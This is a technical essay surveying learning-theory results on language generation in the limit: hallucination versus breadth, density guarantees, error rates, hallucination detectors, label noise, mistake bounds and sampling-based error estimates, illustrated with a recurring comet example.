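Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method uses what they call *critical* candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains everything the learner has read and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also does so. At step t, the learner does the following:

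1. It takes the first t candidates on the list and discards any that leave out a statement it has read.
2. It picks out the critical ones among the rest. Each lies inside the one before, so they form a descending chain.
3. It outputs the lowest-numbered unread statement in the last candidate of the chain.

Let the truth set K be at position k. If an earlier candidate leaves out some truth in K, the learner discards it after reading that truth. There are at most k − 1 such candidates, so eventually every remaining earlier candidate contains K. From then on K is critical, and once t has reached k, K is in the chain. The last candidate in the chain is then K or a subset of K, so every output is true.

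In the following run, the list is K_∞, K_5, K_3, K_1, K_2, K_4, K_6, K_7 and so on, and the truth is K_2.

| Step | Statement read | Chain, from largest to smallest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | K_∞ | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | K_∞, K_5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | K_∞, K_5, K_3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | K_∞, K_5, K_3 | 5 (false) |
| 5 | 6 | K_∞, K_5, K_3, K_2 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | K_∞, K_5, K_3, K_2 | 10 |

The learner errs at step 4 because it has not yet reached K_2 on its list. From step 5 on, it never errs again.

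If the comet returns forever, the chain usually ends in a candidate in which the comet eventually breaks up. That candidate describes the world incorrectly, but everything in it is true because every K_n lies inside K_∞. Generation is therefore easier than identification, since a model can generate from a guess that is too small without saying anything false.

A computer can't always check whether one infinite candidate lies inside another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares only the first m statements of each and keeps increasing m. The method also works on random data. Kalavasis and colleagues show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the probability that the method can still err falls exponentially with the number of examples.

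### Truthful but silent

In the cut-off example, the model that outputs only even-numbered facts is never wrong, but it outputs nothing about the comet, the only matter in dispute. Kalavasis and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model whose only output is "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates, but it shows *mode collapse*, meaning its outputs cover only a narrow part of what it could validly produce.

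Kalavasis and colleagues measure breadth by having the learner name, at each step, the set of all statements it is prepared to make. A learner has *exact breadth* if, from some step on, this set contains every unread truth and no falsehood. This is possible only for identifiable classes, as reported in the section on positive data. A learner has *approximate breadth* if, from some step on, its set contains no falsehood and omits only finitely many truths.

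Approximate breadth is sometimes possible when identification is not. Suppose the statements are numbered, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. No learner can identify this class from positive data, because any finite set of truths is consistent both with every statement being true and with one unread statement being false. But a learner can be prepared to state everything except the lowest-numbered statement it has not read. If statement 7 is false, the learner leaves out only that statement once it has read the first six. If every statement is true, it always leaves out one truth, though which one keeps changing.

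The learner here must keep changing its set to have approximate breadth. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner whose set eventually stops changing can have it only on identifiable classes.

In the cut-off example, even approximate breadth is impossible. A model that states only even-numbered facts leaves out just three truths if the comet breaks up after its third return, but infinitely many if the comet returns forever. A cleverer learner can't avoid this problem. Approximate breadth requires each candidate L to have a finite set T of members such that every smaller candidate containing T leaves out only finitely many members of L. K_∞ has no such set, because any finite set of its members is contained in some K_n, which leaves out infinitely many odd numbers.

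Kalavasis and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If a learner's set of statements can have a property with respect to only one candidate at a time, no learner can guarantee that property with respect to the truth set unless the class is identifiable. One such property is having a lower hallucination rate measured against the truth than against any other candidate. Even a learner that is allowed to err can't guarantee this in the cut-off example.

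Feedback removes the conflict between truthfulness and breadth. With labelled data, a learner can identify every countable class and then produce everything in the truth set. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that feedback in post-training can reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. Correcting the learner's own mistakes has the same effect if the teacher catches every wrong hypothesis the learner would otherwise keep.

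In this game, a learner can stop making errors (line 5 of the argument) without corrections, but it needs them to do so without giving up breadth. Keeping breadth is a large part of the value of corrections for a chatbot, because a sum in arithmetic doesn't help a user who asks about the comet.

### How much a truthful learner can cover

Leaving out only finitely many truths is a strict requirement, since a model that covered half of an infinite set of truths would fail it. Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures the share a learner covers. They put the truths in a fixed order, calculate what share of the first N the learner ever outputs before reading them, and let N grow.

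This share may never settle on one value. The *lower density*, the more demanding measure, is the lowest value that the share keeps coming close to as N grows, and the *upper density* is the highest. Suppose a learner alternately covers and skips blocks of truths, each ten times as long as everything before it. In the long run, the share rises to about 92% (the upper density) at the end of each covered block and falls to about 8% (the lower density) at the end of each skipped one.

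A sparser version of the cut-off example shows how the output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have a density of zero. Only the perfect squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are certain to be true. For each n, the candidate Q_n contains all the squares and every number up to n, while Q_∞ contains all numbers. Suppose the truth is Q_∞, the list is Q_∞, Q_1, Q_2 and so on, and the adversary alternates between the next number that is not a square and the next square. After a few steps, the chain always ends in some Q_n whose only unread members are squares, so the learner outputs only squares. It covers about 1,000 of the first million truths and about 10,000 of the first hundred million.

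A bolder learner does much better on the same class. Whenever it reads a non-square m larger than any it has read before, it guesses by outputting all the unread numbers up to 2m, in order, and then returns to the squares. If the truth is some Q_n, the learner reads only finitely many non-squares, so it makes finitely many guesses and finitely many errors. If the truth is Q_∞, it keeps guessing forever, but none of its guesses is wrong. Because the adversary presents only one number per step, it can present at most about half of the numbers before the learner outputs them, and the learner outputs the rest.

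Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every countable class, some learner stops making errors and still covers a positive share of the truths. Their first method guaranteed a lower density of 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2 later that year. No higher guarantee is possible, even for a learner that knows the truth set from the start, because the players take turns and the adversary can always present the lowest-numbered truth that neither has produced.

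However, density is a crude measure of what users care about. The even numbers have a density of 1 in K_3, because K_3 contains only three odd numbers. A model that states every even-numbered fact therefore scores as complete even though it never mentions the comet. Density also depends on the order in which the truths are listed. If K_∞ is true and the order puts nine odd numbers before each even one, the density of the even numbers falls from 1/2 to 1/10.

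At each step, some learners also name a candidate that they treat as safe, and from some step on, every candidate they name lies inside the truth set. Kleinberg and Wei show that on some classes these candidates must alternate forever between high and low density. In the squares example, if the truth is Q_∞, a learner can name Q_∞ infinitely often but must keep returning to smaller candidates. This is because the data so far always fit some Q_n as well, and if that Q_n were the truth, a learner that stayed with Q_∞ would never have a safe candidate.

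All these results assume that every truth eventually appears in the data, but real text leaves some truths out. Kleinberg and Wei therefore let the adversary present only an infinite subset of the truth set. Generation is still possible for every countable class. If the subset has lower density α in the truth set, the best guaranteed density for the output is α/2, which is 5% when the text covers a tenth of the truths.

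With incomplete data, a learner may eventually output only true statements even if it can never identify a candidate free of falsehoods. Suppose the statements are numbered, exactly one is false, its number is odd, and the data contain only even-numbered statements. Any odd number could then be the false statement's number, so the learner can't identify such a candidate. But if at step t it outputs only statements numbered above t, all its outputs are true once t reaches that number.

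### What questions add

Generation from a countable class requires no feedback, so asking a checker questions can help only with uncountable classes. Even then, a fixed number of questions doesn't help, as discussed in the section on labelled data, because a learner that asks no questions can imitate one that does by taking the answers from the data. The proof by Bai and colleagues also has to account for later questions that may depend on earlier answers.

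The imitator deals with this by replaying the game from the beginning at every step, using the latest data to answer each question. Suppose the original learner asks two questions. When the first answer changes from "no" to "yes", the learner may ask a different second question, and its answer may start as "no" again. The pair of answers can therefore only move forwards through this sequence: no and no, no and yes, yes and no, yes and yes. With i questions there are at most 2^i sets of answers, and the imitator again moves through them in a fixed order, so the answers eventually stop changing. The final answers must be correct, because if a true statement still had the answer "no", it would eventually appear in the data and change that answer. From then on, the imitator gives the same outputs as the original learner.

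Unlimited questions do add power. An example adapted from one of their proofs has two numbered lists of statements, A and B. Either everything on list A is true, or, from some point on, everything on list B is true. The remaining statements can be true or false in any combination, so the class is uncountable.

Every learner that can't ask questions fails on this class. The adversary presents statements from list B until the learner outputs a later one from that list. The learner must eventually do so, because the truths already presented from list A might be the only ones in it. The adversary then makes the learner's output false by never presenting it, presents the next statement from list A, and continues with list B beyond that output. By repeating these steps for ever, the adversary presents all of list A, so the truth set belongs to the class, yet the learner errs infinitely often.

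A learner with unlimited questions asks about the statements on list A one by one, and outputs statements from that list until it gets the answer "no". That answer implies that the statements on list B are all true from some point on, so the learner then outputs later and later statements from B. If list A contains no falsehood, the learner never stops asking. If it stopped after a fixed number of questions, it could miss a falsehood further down the list.

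### Errors that become rare but never stop

Generation in the limit allows only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes this by letting errors continue forever but limiting how often they occur. A learner has a hallucination rate of at most β if, for every number greater than β, the share of errors among its first t outputs eventually stays below that number as t grows. A rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors, as long as their share of the outputs tends to zero.

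Panigrahi and colleagues construct an uncountable class on which every learner errs infinitely often in the worst case, but some learner has an error rate of zero. Each statement belongs to a junction on a road that forks in two at every junction. The first junction has one statement, each junction at the second level has two, each at the third level has three, and so on. The truth set consists of all the statements along one endless route.

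When the learner reads a statement from a junction, the route must pass through that junction, and all the statements there must be true. The learner can therefore output another of them, unless the adversary has already presented them all. It then has to guess, at most once per junction. To present every statement at m junctions, the adversary needs at least 1 + 2 + ... + m steps. The learner therefore makes at most 1,413 errors in its first million outputs, or about 0.14%, and the share keeps falling. But the errors can continue forever, because each time the learner guesses a statement further along one road, the adversary can take the other.

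On other classes, even the best learner has a positive error rate. Suppose each junction has five roads leading onwards, three statements that are certain to be true if the route passes through it, and eight others of which exactly one is true. The adversary presents the three certain statements first, then one of the eight that the learner has not output, and then takes a road on which the learner has made no guesses. The learner can be right only at the first two of the four steps, so half of its outputs are wrong, no matter how long it continues. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every β above zero, there is a class whose lowest achievable error rate is β.

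In the most extreme case, the class contains every infinite set of numbers. The adversary can then make every output false by always presenting a number larger than any either player has produced so far.

We can infer little from these examples about how often real models must err, because they require uncountable classes and an adversary that decides what is true after seeing the learner's output, as in the diagonal argument about inevitable hallucination. They do show that driving the error rate to zero is different from eventually making no more errors. On the first class, even the best possible learner can do only the former.

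An error rate can also be misleading because it counts repeated outputs separately. A learner that repeats one unread truth 99 times for each new falsehood has an error rate of 1%, but almost all its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and again find that every positive error rate is the best possible for some class.

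Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Suppose the powers of two are certain to be true and any combination of other numbers may be true. A learner can output powers of two without erring. If it also outputs other numbers, the adversary can make all of those false and still include so many numbers in the truth set that the powers of two have density zero in it.

Allowing errors can, however, make a learner faster. The bolder learner in the squares example covers half of the truths, but the adversary can delay it arbitrarily long by presenting only squares. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets deadlines. The i-th truth counts as covered only if the learner outputs it by step D(i). The paper proves that, however generous the deadlines are, there are countable classes on which a learner that eventually stops making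 errors can have a lower density of zero.

The squares example is one of these classes. The adversary presents only squares, as if they were the whole truth. A learner that eventually stops erring must at some point stop outputting other numbers. The adversary then waits until so many deadlines have passed that the squares and the learner's earlier guesses make up a tiny share of the numbers due. It presents 2, waits in the same way, presents 3, and so on. The truth is then Q_∞, and at infinitely many times the learner has missed almost all the deadlines so far.

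A learner can avoid this by continuing to take rare risks. Suppose the i-th truth must appear by step i². At steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the learner outputs the lowest number that neither it nor the adversary has produced. By step i², each of the first i numbers has then appeared in the data or the outputs. If the truth is Q_3, the learner never stops making errors, but it makes at most 1,000 in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million. At the other steps it can use Kleinberg and Wei's method, which secures its share when the adversary presents truths quickly.

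Ganju and colleagues combine the two methods in a similar way, but choose the risky steps at random. For every countable class, their learner has a lower density of 1/2 and an error rate that tends to zero, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly in i. Deadlines such as 10i are too tight because, while the adversary presents only squares, a learner would have to spend a fixed share of its steps on risky statements to cover a fixed share of the truths in time. If those statements were false, its error rate could not tend to zero.

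Ganju and colleagues conclude that a learner must hallucinate to achieve breadth on time. This conclusion depends on a rule of the game that the learner must assert its guesses in the same way as everything else. People don't have to follow that rule; an astronomer who predicts a comet's next return, for example, can call it a prediction.

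## Can anyone tell whether the model still errs?

A model may have made its last error without anyone knowing, so people who want to rely on it need a way to tell from outside whether it still errs. Karbasi and colleagues call a procedure for this a *hallucination detector*. In their game, the detector reads data about the truth set K, checks whether individual statements are in G, the set of statements the model produces, and must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model hallucinates. G can be any set of statements but stays the same throughout the game.

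The verdict concerns the model as a whole. Judging statements one at a time is much easier in the limit, even when the data contain only true statements. A detector can label each statement false until it appears in the data and true afterwards, and each label will eventually be right. But this detector is useless in practice because it rejects every true statement that has not yet appeared. Practical detectors usually judge single answers too. For example, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat detection as statistical hypothesis testing.

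### Detection from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with positive data, a countable class has a successful detector if and only if a learner can identify the class.

Suppose first that a learner can identify the class. At step t, the detector does the following:

1. It passes the new true statement to the learner, which guesses a candidate L.
2. It asks which of the first t statements in the domain are in G.
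3. It declares that the model errs if any of those statements in G lies outside L, and otherwise that the model does not err.

L is the truth set from some step t* on. If the model is faultless, nothing in G lies outside K, so the verdict is right from t* on. If the model errs and its lowest-numbered falsehood is statement m, the verdict is right once t has reached both t* and m.

Before step t*, the detector can report an error in a model that makes none. Suppose a comet appears every six years, and a model correctly asserts that it appears in years 12, 24, 36 and so on. The first historical record is from year 60, so the learner from the earlier example guesses the multiples of 60. A detector that checks the first hundred years finds that the model asserts year 12, which is not a multiple of 60, and reports an error. The next record, from year 24, changes the guess to the multiples of 12,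 and the detector stops reporting an error.

For the other direction, suppose the class has a successful detector. A learner that reads only true statements can rule out candidates that leave out a truth, but not candidates that are too large. A detector can reject the large ones if the learner presents each candidate to it as though it were a model's output. At step t, the learner does the following:

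1. It takes the first t candidates and keeps those that contain everything it has read.
2. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each of these, with the candidate in the place of G. The learner can answer the detector's questions because it can check whether any statement belongs to any candidate.
3. It guesses the first candidate that the detector declares free of errors.

Let K first appear at position k on the list. The data eventually rule out every earlier candidate that leaves out a truth. Each of the other earlier candidates contains all of K and at least one falsehood, so the detector eventually rejects it for good. The detector also eventually accepts K for good. Because only k candidates are involved, all of this happens by some finite step, and from then on the learner guesses K. The detector may still be wrong about later candidates, but the learner stops at K before reaching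 them.

No learner can identify the cut-off example from positive data, so no detector can succeed on it either. Suppose the model asserts every statement, so that it errs if the comet ever breaks up and is faultless if the comet returns for ever. The adversary follows the same stages as in Gold's proof, but ends each one when the detector reports that the model errs. A successful detector must eventually report this in every stage, because the candidate presented in that stage might be the truth. When every stage ends this way, the truth is K_∞ and the model is faultless, but the detector reports an error infinitely often.

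The detector fails even if it knows in advance that the model asserts everything. Knowing all of a model's outputs therefore isn't enough, because the detector still lacks information about the comet.

### Detection with labels

With labelled data, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector reports no error until a statement that the model asserts appears in the data labelled "false", and it reports an error from then on. If the model errs, it asserts at least one falsehood, and the label for that falsehood eventually arrives, so the detector eventually reports the error. If the model does not err, no such statement exists, so the detector never reports an error.

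Karbasi and colleagues' proof needs a small correction. Their detector flags any mismatch between a label and what the model asserts, even when the model has only omitted a true statement. It would therefore flag the model that states only even-numbered facts as soon as it was given the label "true" for statement 1. Ignoring the "true" labels, as above, repairs the proof.

The corrected proof does not use the hypothesis class, so it also works for uncountable classes, including ones that no learner can identify even with labels. It does not need Premise 1 of the argument for correction, that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. It does not need the "true" labels either, since a complete list of falsehoods is enough.

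A learner can have a complete list of falsehoods and still fail at identification. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that reads examples of a language K and of a harmful language H, and must identify the safe part of K, which is everything in K but not in H. In one of the paper's constructions, every statement outside the safe part eventually appears with the label "harmful", yet the learner never settles on an answer. The paper attributes such failures to incomplete negative examples, but in this case the list is complete. The learner fails because a statement presented as a member of K may later turn out to be harmful as well, so the learner can never treat a statement as definitely safe. A detector could still use the same list to find out whether a fixed model ever produces anything harmful.

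### Confirming and excluding error

One verdict can be more certain than the other. Suppose the comet breaks up after its third return, so K is K_3, and the labels arrive in the same order as in the earlier examples. The table shows the detector's verdicts on three models.

| Label revealed | Model that asserts everything | Model that asserts K_5 | Model that asserts only even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
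| 2 is true | does not err | does not err | does not err |
| 1 is true | does not err | does not err | does not err |
| 11 is false | errs | does not err | does not err |
| 5 is true | errs | does not err | does not err |
| 4 is true | errs | does not err | does not err |
| 7 is false | errs | errs | does not err |

The third label proves that the model that asserts everything errs, and no later label can change this. The model that asserts K_5 also errs, but the detector clears it five times before the label for 7 arrives. The last model does not err, but after five labels its record is the same as that of the model that asserts K_5.

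If the comet returns forever, the detector always reports no error in the model that asserts everything. These reports are all correct, but no finite number of labels can prove them. The claim "this model does not err" can therefore be refuted but never verified, like "all ravens are black", whereas "this model errs" can be verified. The detector changes its verdict at most once, when it finds an error, and the verdict is certain only after that change.

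This asymmetry would remain even if the detector knew the truth set. Suppose a detector knows that K is K_3 and has checked the first billion statements, finding that the model asserts only the even-numbered ones. The model might still assert statement 2,000,000,001, which is false. A proof about the model's program might rule this out, but the detector in the game can ask only about individual statements.

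### From the theorem to human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that their results help explain why methods such as RLHF "have proven so crucial" to the reliability of language models. The theorem supports part of this conclusion. Labelled falsehoods can settle questions that no amount of true text can, as the cut-off example shows. Karbasi and colleagues also cite experiments in which a classifier trained on sentences marked true or false did better than methods based on a model's own probabilities. But they overstate the case when they call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detection, because by their own theorem a detector can work without them whenever the class is identifiable from positive data.

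The theorem is also about judging a model, not changing it as RLHF does, so it doesn't imply that training on a verdict removes the falsehood or avoids creating others. The theorem's labelled data satisfy premises 2 and 3 by definition, meaning that someone finds every falsehood and the verdicts are right, so the theorem can't be evidence that human feedback satisfies them.

In practice, people label only a sample of statements. How much this matters depends on how closely the statements are connected. In the cut-off example, one labelled falsehood can be enough, because it rules out K_∞ and true statements alone can identify any other candidate. The label helps even if the model being tested never asserts that falsehood. But a label for one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's, so if a model is wrong about a single birthday outside the sample, the detector may never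 detect the error. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods reliable detection requires in general.

A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to train a detector to recognise similar errors, but experiments give little reason to expect it to recognise other kinds. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two detectors came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful question answering, after training on only 250 labelled examples. However, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that every method they analysed performed close to random on data unlike its training data. Some of the good results are also doubtful. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9% under measures closer to human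 judgement, and that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex methods.

The theorem also requires the model to stay fixed, but RLHF changes it after each round of feedback. Suppose developers release a new version at every step, and the detector must judge the current one. An adversary who chooses the versions can then make the detector wrong every time, even if the detector knows that K is K_3. At each step, the detector checks finitely many statements and finds that the new version asserts only the even-numbered ones. If the detector reports no errors, the adversary has that version also assert one large odd-numbered statement that the detector did not check. If it reports an error, the adversary has that version assert only even-numbered statements. With a fixed model, the detector would eventually check the hidden falsehood, but here the developers replace each version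 before that happens.

If the updates stop, the detector will eventually judge the last version correctly. Until then, it can test each new version on known falsehoods, but finding one version free of errors does not show that the next one is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, acknowledges this difficulty. Its logs do not record which build of the model was tested, and it warns that updates may change the model's behaviour.

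### Wrong labels

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open whether detection is still possible when the negative examples contain mistakes. In the cut-off example, a single mistake is enough to prevent it if each statement gets only one label. K_3 and K_4 differ only about statement 7. If 7 is labeled "false" and every other label fits both candidates, the truth may be K_3 with no mistakes or K_4 with one. A model that asserts K_4 errs in the first case but not in the second, and the detector receives the same labels in both, so it can't tell whether the model errs.

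Other kinds of feedback can be more robust. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) studies a learner that receives pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which one. Suppose exactly one statement in the whole domain is false. Every correct pair then contains it, so only mistaken pairs leave it out, while infinitely many pairs leave out any given true statement. The learner can therefore find the false statement by counting the pairs that leave out each statement, despite any finite number of mistaken pairs. With positive data, one mistake makes the same class unlearnable, because a stream that includes every statement is then consistent with any one of them being false.

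Karbasi and colleagues' method for turning a learner into a detector works for any kind of data, so a detector can succeed wherever a learner can identify the truth from such pairs. But Li and colleagues show that no two hypotheses can be told apart if the number of mistaken pairs is allowed to grow without limit, however slowly. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, ask how little extra information is enough for identification, and any answer would also apply to detection.

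Wrong labels also distort tests of practical detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when language models supplied the test labels, detectors based on language models looked better than they were.

### Error rates above a threshold

A user may not mind an occasional error, so Karbasi and colleagues suggest a detector that only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Panigrahi and colleagues define long-run error rates for learners that generate statements, but do not ask whether an observer can tell what those rates are.

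Judging whether a model's error rate is too high is harder in the limit than detecting a single error, though it may seem easier. Suppose the detector knows that K is K_3 and must say whether more than 1% of the model's statements, taken in numerical order, are false in the long run. The adversary lets the model assert only falsehoods until they exceed 2% of its statements so far and the detector has declared the rate too high. It then lets the model assert only truths until the share of falsehoods is below 0.5% and the detector has declared the rate acceptable. The detector must eventually give each verdict, because either stretch might continue forever. The adversary repeats this cycle, so the detector never settles on a verdict, whether the "long-run rate" means the highest or the lowest value to which the share keeps returning.

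The detector can succeed if the share of falsehoods approaches a limit other than 1%. It checks whether the share so far is above or below 1%, and as the number of statements grows, its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct. But it can't be certain at any step, since the share may still be far from its limit. A random sample of answers can support a more limited claim at a known time. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), for example, bounds how far an estimated hallucination rate is likely to be from the true one.

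## What a guarantee at a known time requires

A hospital that must decide today whether to use a model needs a *guarantee at a known time*, which is a limit on the model's errors that somebody can state before using the model, or at the latest when it answers. The limit might be a number of examples after which the errors stop, a maximum number of errors, or a maximum error rate. The guarantee might also be a rule that the model outputs "I don't know" whenever it could be wrong.

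### A number of examples fixed in advance

In generation in the limit, the step of the last error can depend on both the truth set and the order of the data. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) defines two stricter standards. In *non-uniform generation*, the number of distinct examples the learner needs before its errors stop may depend on the truth set but not on the order. In *uniform generation*, one number works for every truth set and every order. A developer can count the distinct examples a model has read, so with uniform generation the developer can know when the errors have stopped, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses and the examples are all true.

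Li, Raman and Tewari prove that non-uniform generation is possible for every countable class, but this may not let anyone know when the errors will stop. Suppose that statements are numbered and the false ones could be any finite set. A learner that outputs only statements numbered t or higher at step t makes its last error by step m, where m is the number of the last false statement. This holds for every order of the data, but only someone who knows m can state the bound. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) point out in *No-Regret Language Generation* that for any number of steps T, some truth set makes all of a learner's first T outputs false.

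For a finite class, uniform generation is always possible. Suppose the class has two candidates with exactly 1,000 statements in common. If the adversary presents those 1,000 first, every unread statement belongs to at most one candidate, so the learner's next output may be false. The next new example rules out one candidate.

Some groups of candidates may share only finitely many statements, and the largest such overlap determines how many examples the learner needs. Once the learner has read more distinct examples than there are statements in that overlap, the candidates that still fit must share infinitely many statements, and it can safely output a shared statement it hasn't read. In the cut-off example, every group of candidates shares all the even numbers, so the learner needs no examples.

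In other classes the overlap can be enormous. *Language Generation: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidates, both containing strings made from 20 numbered symbols. In one candidate, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The other candidate swaps the two rules. A string that belongs to both contains every symbol exactly once, and there are about 2.4 quintillion such strings. Either candidate can be described in fewer than 150 characters, but a learner that has read all the shared strings still can't tell which symbols it may repeat.

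Butoi and Cotterell's estimate of two trillion examples was for ten candidates from a simple family. For ten arbitrary regular languages described by machines of the same size (at most five states), the upper bound of Arenas and colleagues is 2^9,765,625 examples, a number with about 2.9 million digits. They also prove that some families need a number of examples that grows doubly exponentially. Classes that a learner can identify in the limit may not need fewer examples. Angluin's pattern languages are identifiable, yet two of them can share 2^n strings when the longer pattern has only 44n symbols.

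For context-free languages, the number of examples a learner needs exists, but no program can calculate it for every pair of grammars. The proof turns any computer program into two grammars. One grammar checks every second step in a record of the program's run, and the other checks the steps in between. If the program stops after t steps, the strings that both grammars allow are records of its run. Each step ends with either of two interchangeable markers, so there are 2^t such strings. Anyone who could calculate how many examples a learner needs would have an upper limit on t. They could run the program for that long, and if it had not stopped by then, they would know it never would, which would solve the halting problem.

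The halting problem causes the same trouble for *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probability of every provable statement approaches 100%. But the paper proves that no computable function can give, for each provable statement, a step after which its probability stays above 99%, or any other chosen level below 100%. If such a function existed, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable. It would search simultaneously for a proof and for a probability below the chosen level after the step the function gives. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable statement stays away from 100%. Beyond this result, the paper leaves open how the algorithm's running time is related to its speed of convergence.

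These results are for the worst case. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible if the languages that arise in practice have small overlaps, but nobody has measured those overlaps.

A learner that can ask questions may not need examples. It can pick two remaining candidates and ask about a statement they disagree on, and the answer will rule out at least one of them. So for 1,024 candidates, 1,023 truthful answers are enough, and ten are enough if the learner can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates in half. Butoi and Cotterell show that questions that split the candidates in half may not exist. In their example, each candidate requires every symbol except one to appear exactly once, and lets the remaining symbol appear any number of times. Whatever string the learner asks about, one of the two possible answers rules out at most one candidate.

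### A fixed number of mistakes

Bounding the number of mistakes a learner makes is often easier than saying when they will end. Suppose a learner has 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is right, and must predict whether each statement is true before it sees the label. It predicts whatever most of the remaining hypotheses imply. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong too, and the learner discards them. The first mistake leaves at most 512 hypotheses, the second at most 256, and the tenth only the right one, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

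Nobody can say when the tenth mistake will come. After nine mistakes there may be two hypotheses left that disagree about a single statement, which may come up tomorrow, in ten years or never. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) note in *Knows What It Knows* that when an adversary chooses the questions, a limit on the number of mistakes does not limit when the last one happens. An observer who has counted ten mistakes can be certain that there will be no more, as with Putnam's known limit on changes of mind, but after only three the observer knows just that there may be up to seven more.

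Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, obtain the same limit for a learner that generates statements and never hears whether they are true. The learner gives every candidate a weight of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. It outputs the unread statement whose candidates have the greatest combined weight.
2. It reads a new true statement and discards the candidates that leave it out.
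3. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that leaves out its own last output.

The truth set leaves out every false output, so each mistake doubles the truth set's weight. But the total weight never rises. The learner could have output the statement it read in step 2, so the candidates containing that statement weigh no more than those containing its actual output. The doubling adds at most the weight of the candidates that leave out the actual output, so the new total is at most the old one. With 1,024 candidates, the total starts at 1,024, or 2^10, so the truth set's weight can double at most ten times.

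In the example with 20 symbols, this learner makes at most one mistake, but it may come after 2.4 quintillion correct outputs. A developer who watched only the outputs would see a long record of success but have no reason to think that the risk of a mistake had passed.

For a finite class, the same learner also makes its last mistake as early as any learner can guarantee. For an infinite list, keeping mistakes few conflicts with making the last one early. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that makes at most 60 mistakes if the truth set is at position one million, and this limit grows logarithmically with the position. But they also construct a list on which any learner that settles on early candidates about as soon as possible makes mistakes in proportion to the position. The candidates on this list share long finite runs of statements. At the end of each run, the learner must favour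 either the current candidate or all the later ones. If it favours the later ones, it risks a very late mistake if the current one is the truth. If it always favours the current one, it makes a mistake at the end of every run until it reaches the truth. With either kind of learner, a developer who doesn't know the position of the truth can't state the limit on mistakes in advance.

A learner can have a guaranteed limit on its mistakes up to a known step and still never stop making them, and the reverse is also possible. Li, Raman and Tewari divide the statements into blocks of one, two, three and more, with at most one falsehood in each block. If the number of outputs is fixed in advance at a million, a learner can take them all from one block of two million, without repeats, and make at most one mistake. A learner that must continue forever eventually uses up each block, and an adversary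 can make one of its outputs false in block after block, so its mistakes never end. If there are only finitely many falsehoods in total, some learner always stops making mistakes eventually, but no learner can guarantee even one correct answer in its first million.

The value of a limit on mistakes depends on how much harm one mistake can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers settings in which a small number of bad decisions never matters much. Developers can then aim for good average performance and keep retraining the model on new data. When users start asking different kinds of questions, the model may do badly for a while, but it does little total harm while it adjusts. Christiano compares this with a *regret bound*, which limits how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed hypothesis, but he adds that such bounds usually can't be obtained for neural networks.

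The stakes are low for a model that recommends films. If it makes ten bad recommendations at unknown times, its users lose ten evenings. They are high for a model that recommends drug doses, because any one of its ten mistakes could kill a patient. Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate an easier problem, and doesn't expect the assumption to hold for AI in general. When the stakes are high, people need to know how likely the next answer is to be wrong, and they can't learn that from a limit of ten mistakes.

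### Checking a random sample

A random sample can provide that information. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 of a model's claims at random, and accurate checkers find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. This works for any truth set and any model, and doesn't require the truth to be among the model's hypotheses.

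An upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate still allows a service that makes a billion claims a day to make a million false ones. To lower the bound to one false claim a day, checkers would have to examine about three billion claims without finding an error. If the sample contains one error, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 claims instead of 3,000.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the sample came from. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns drug doses, and the model gets all of these wrong. A sample of 3,000 will contain no such question about three times in four. The overall error rate is below 0.1%, so the statistics are correct, but they are useless to a hospital that asks only about doses. The hospital would need a separate sample of 3,000 questions about doses, and a new one if the questions changed.

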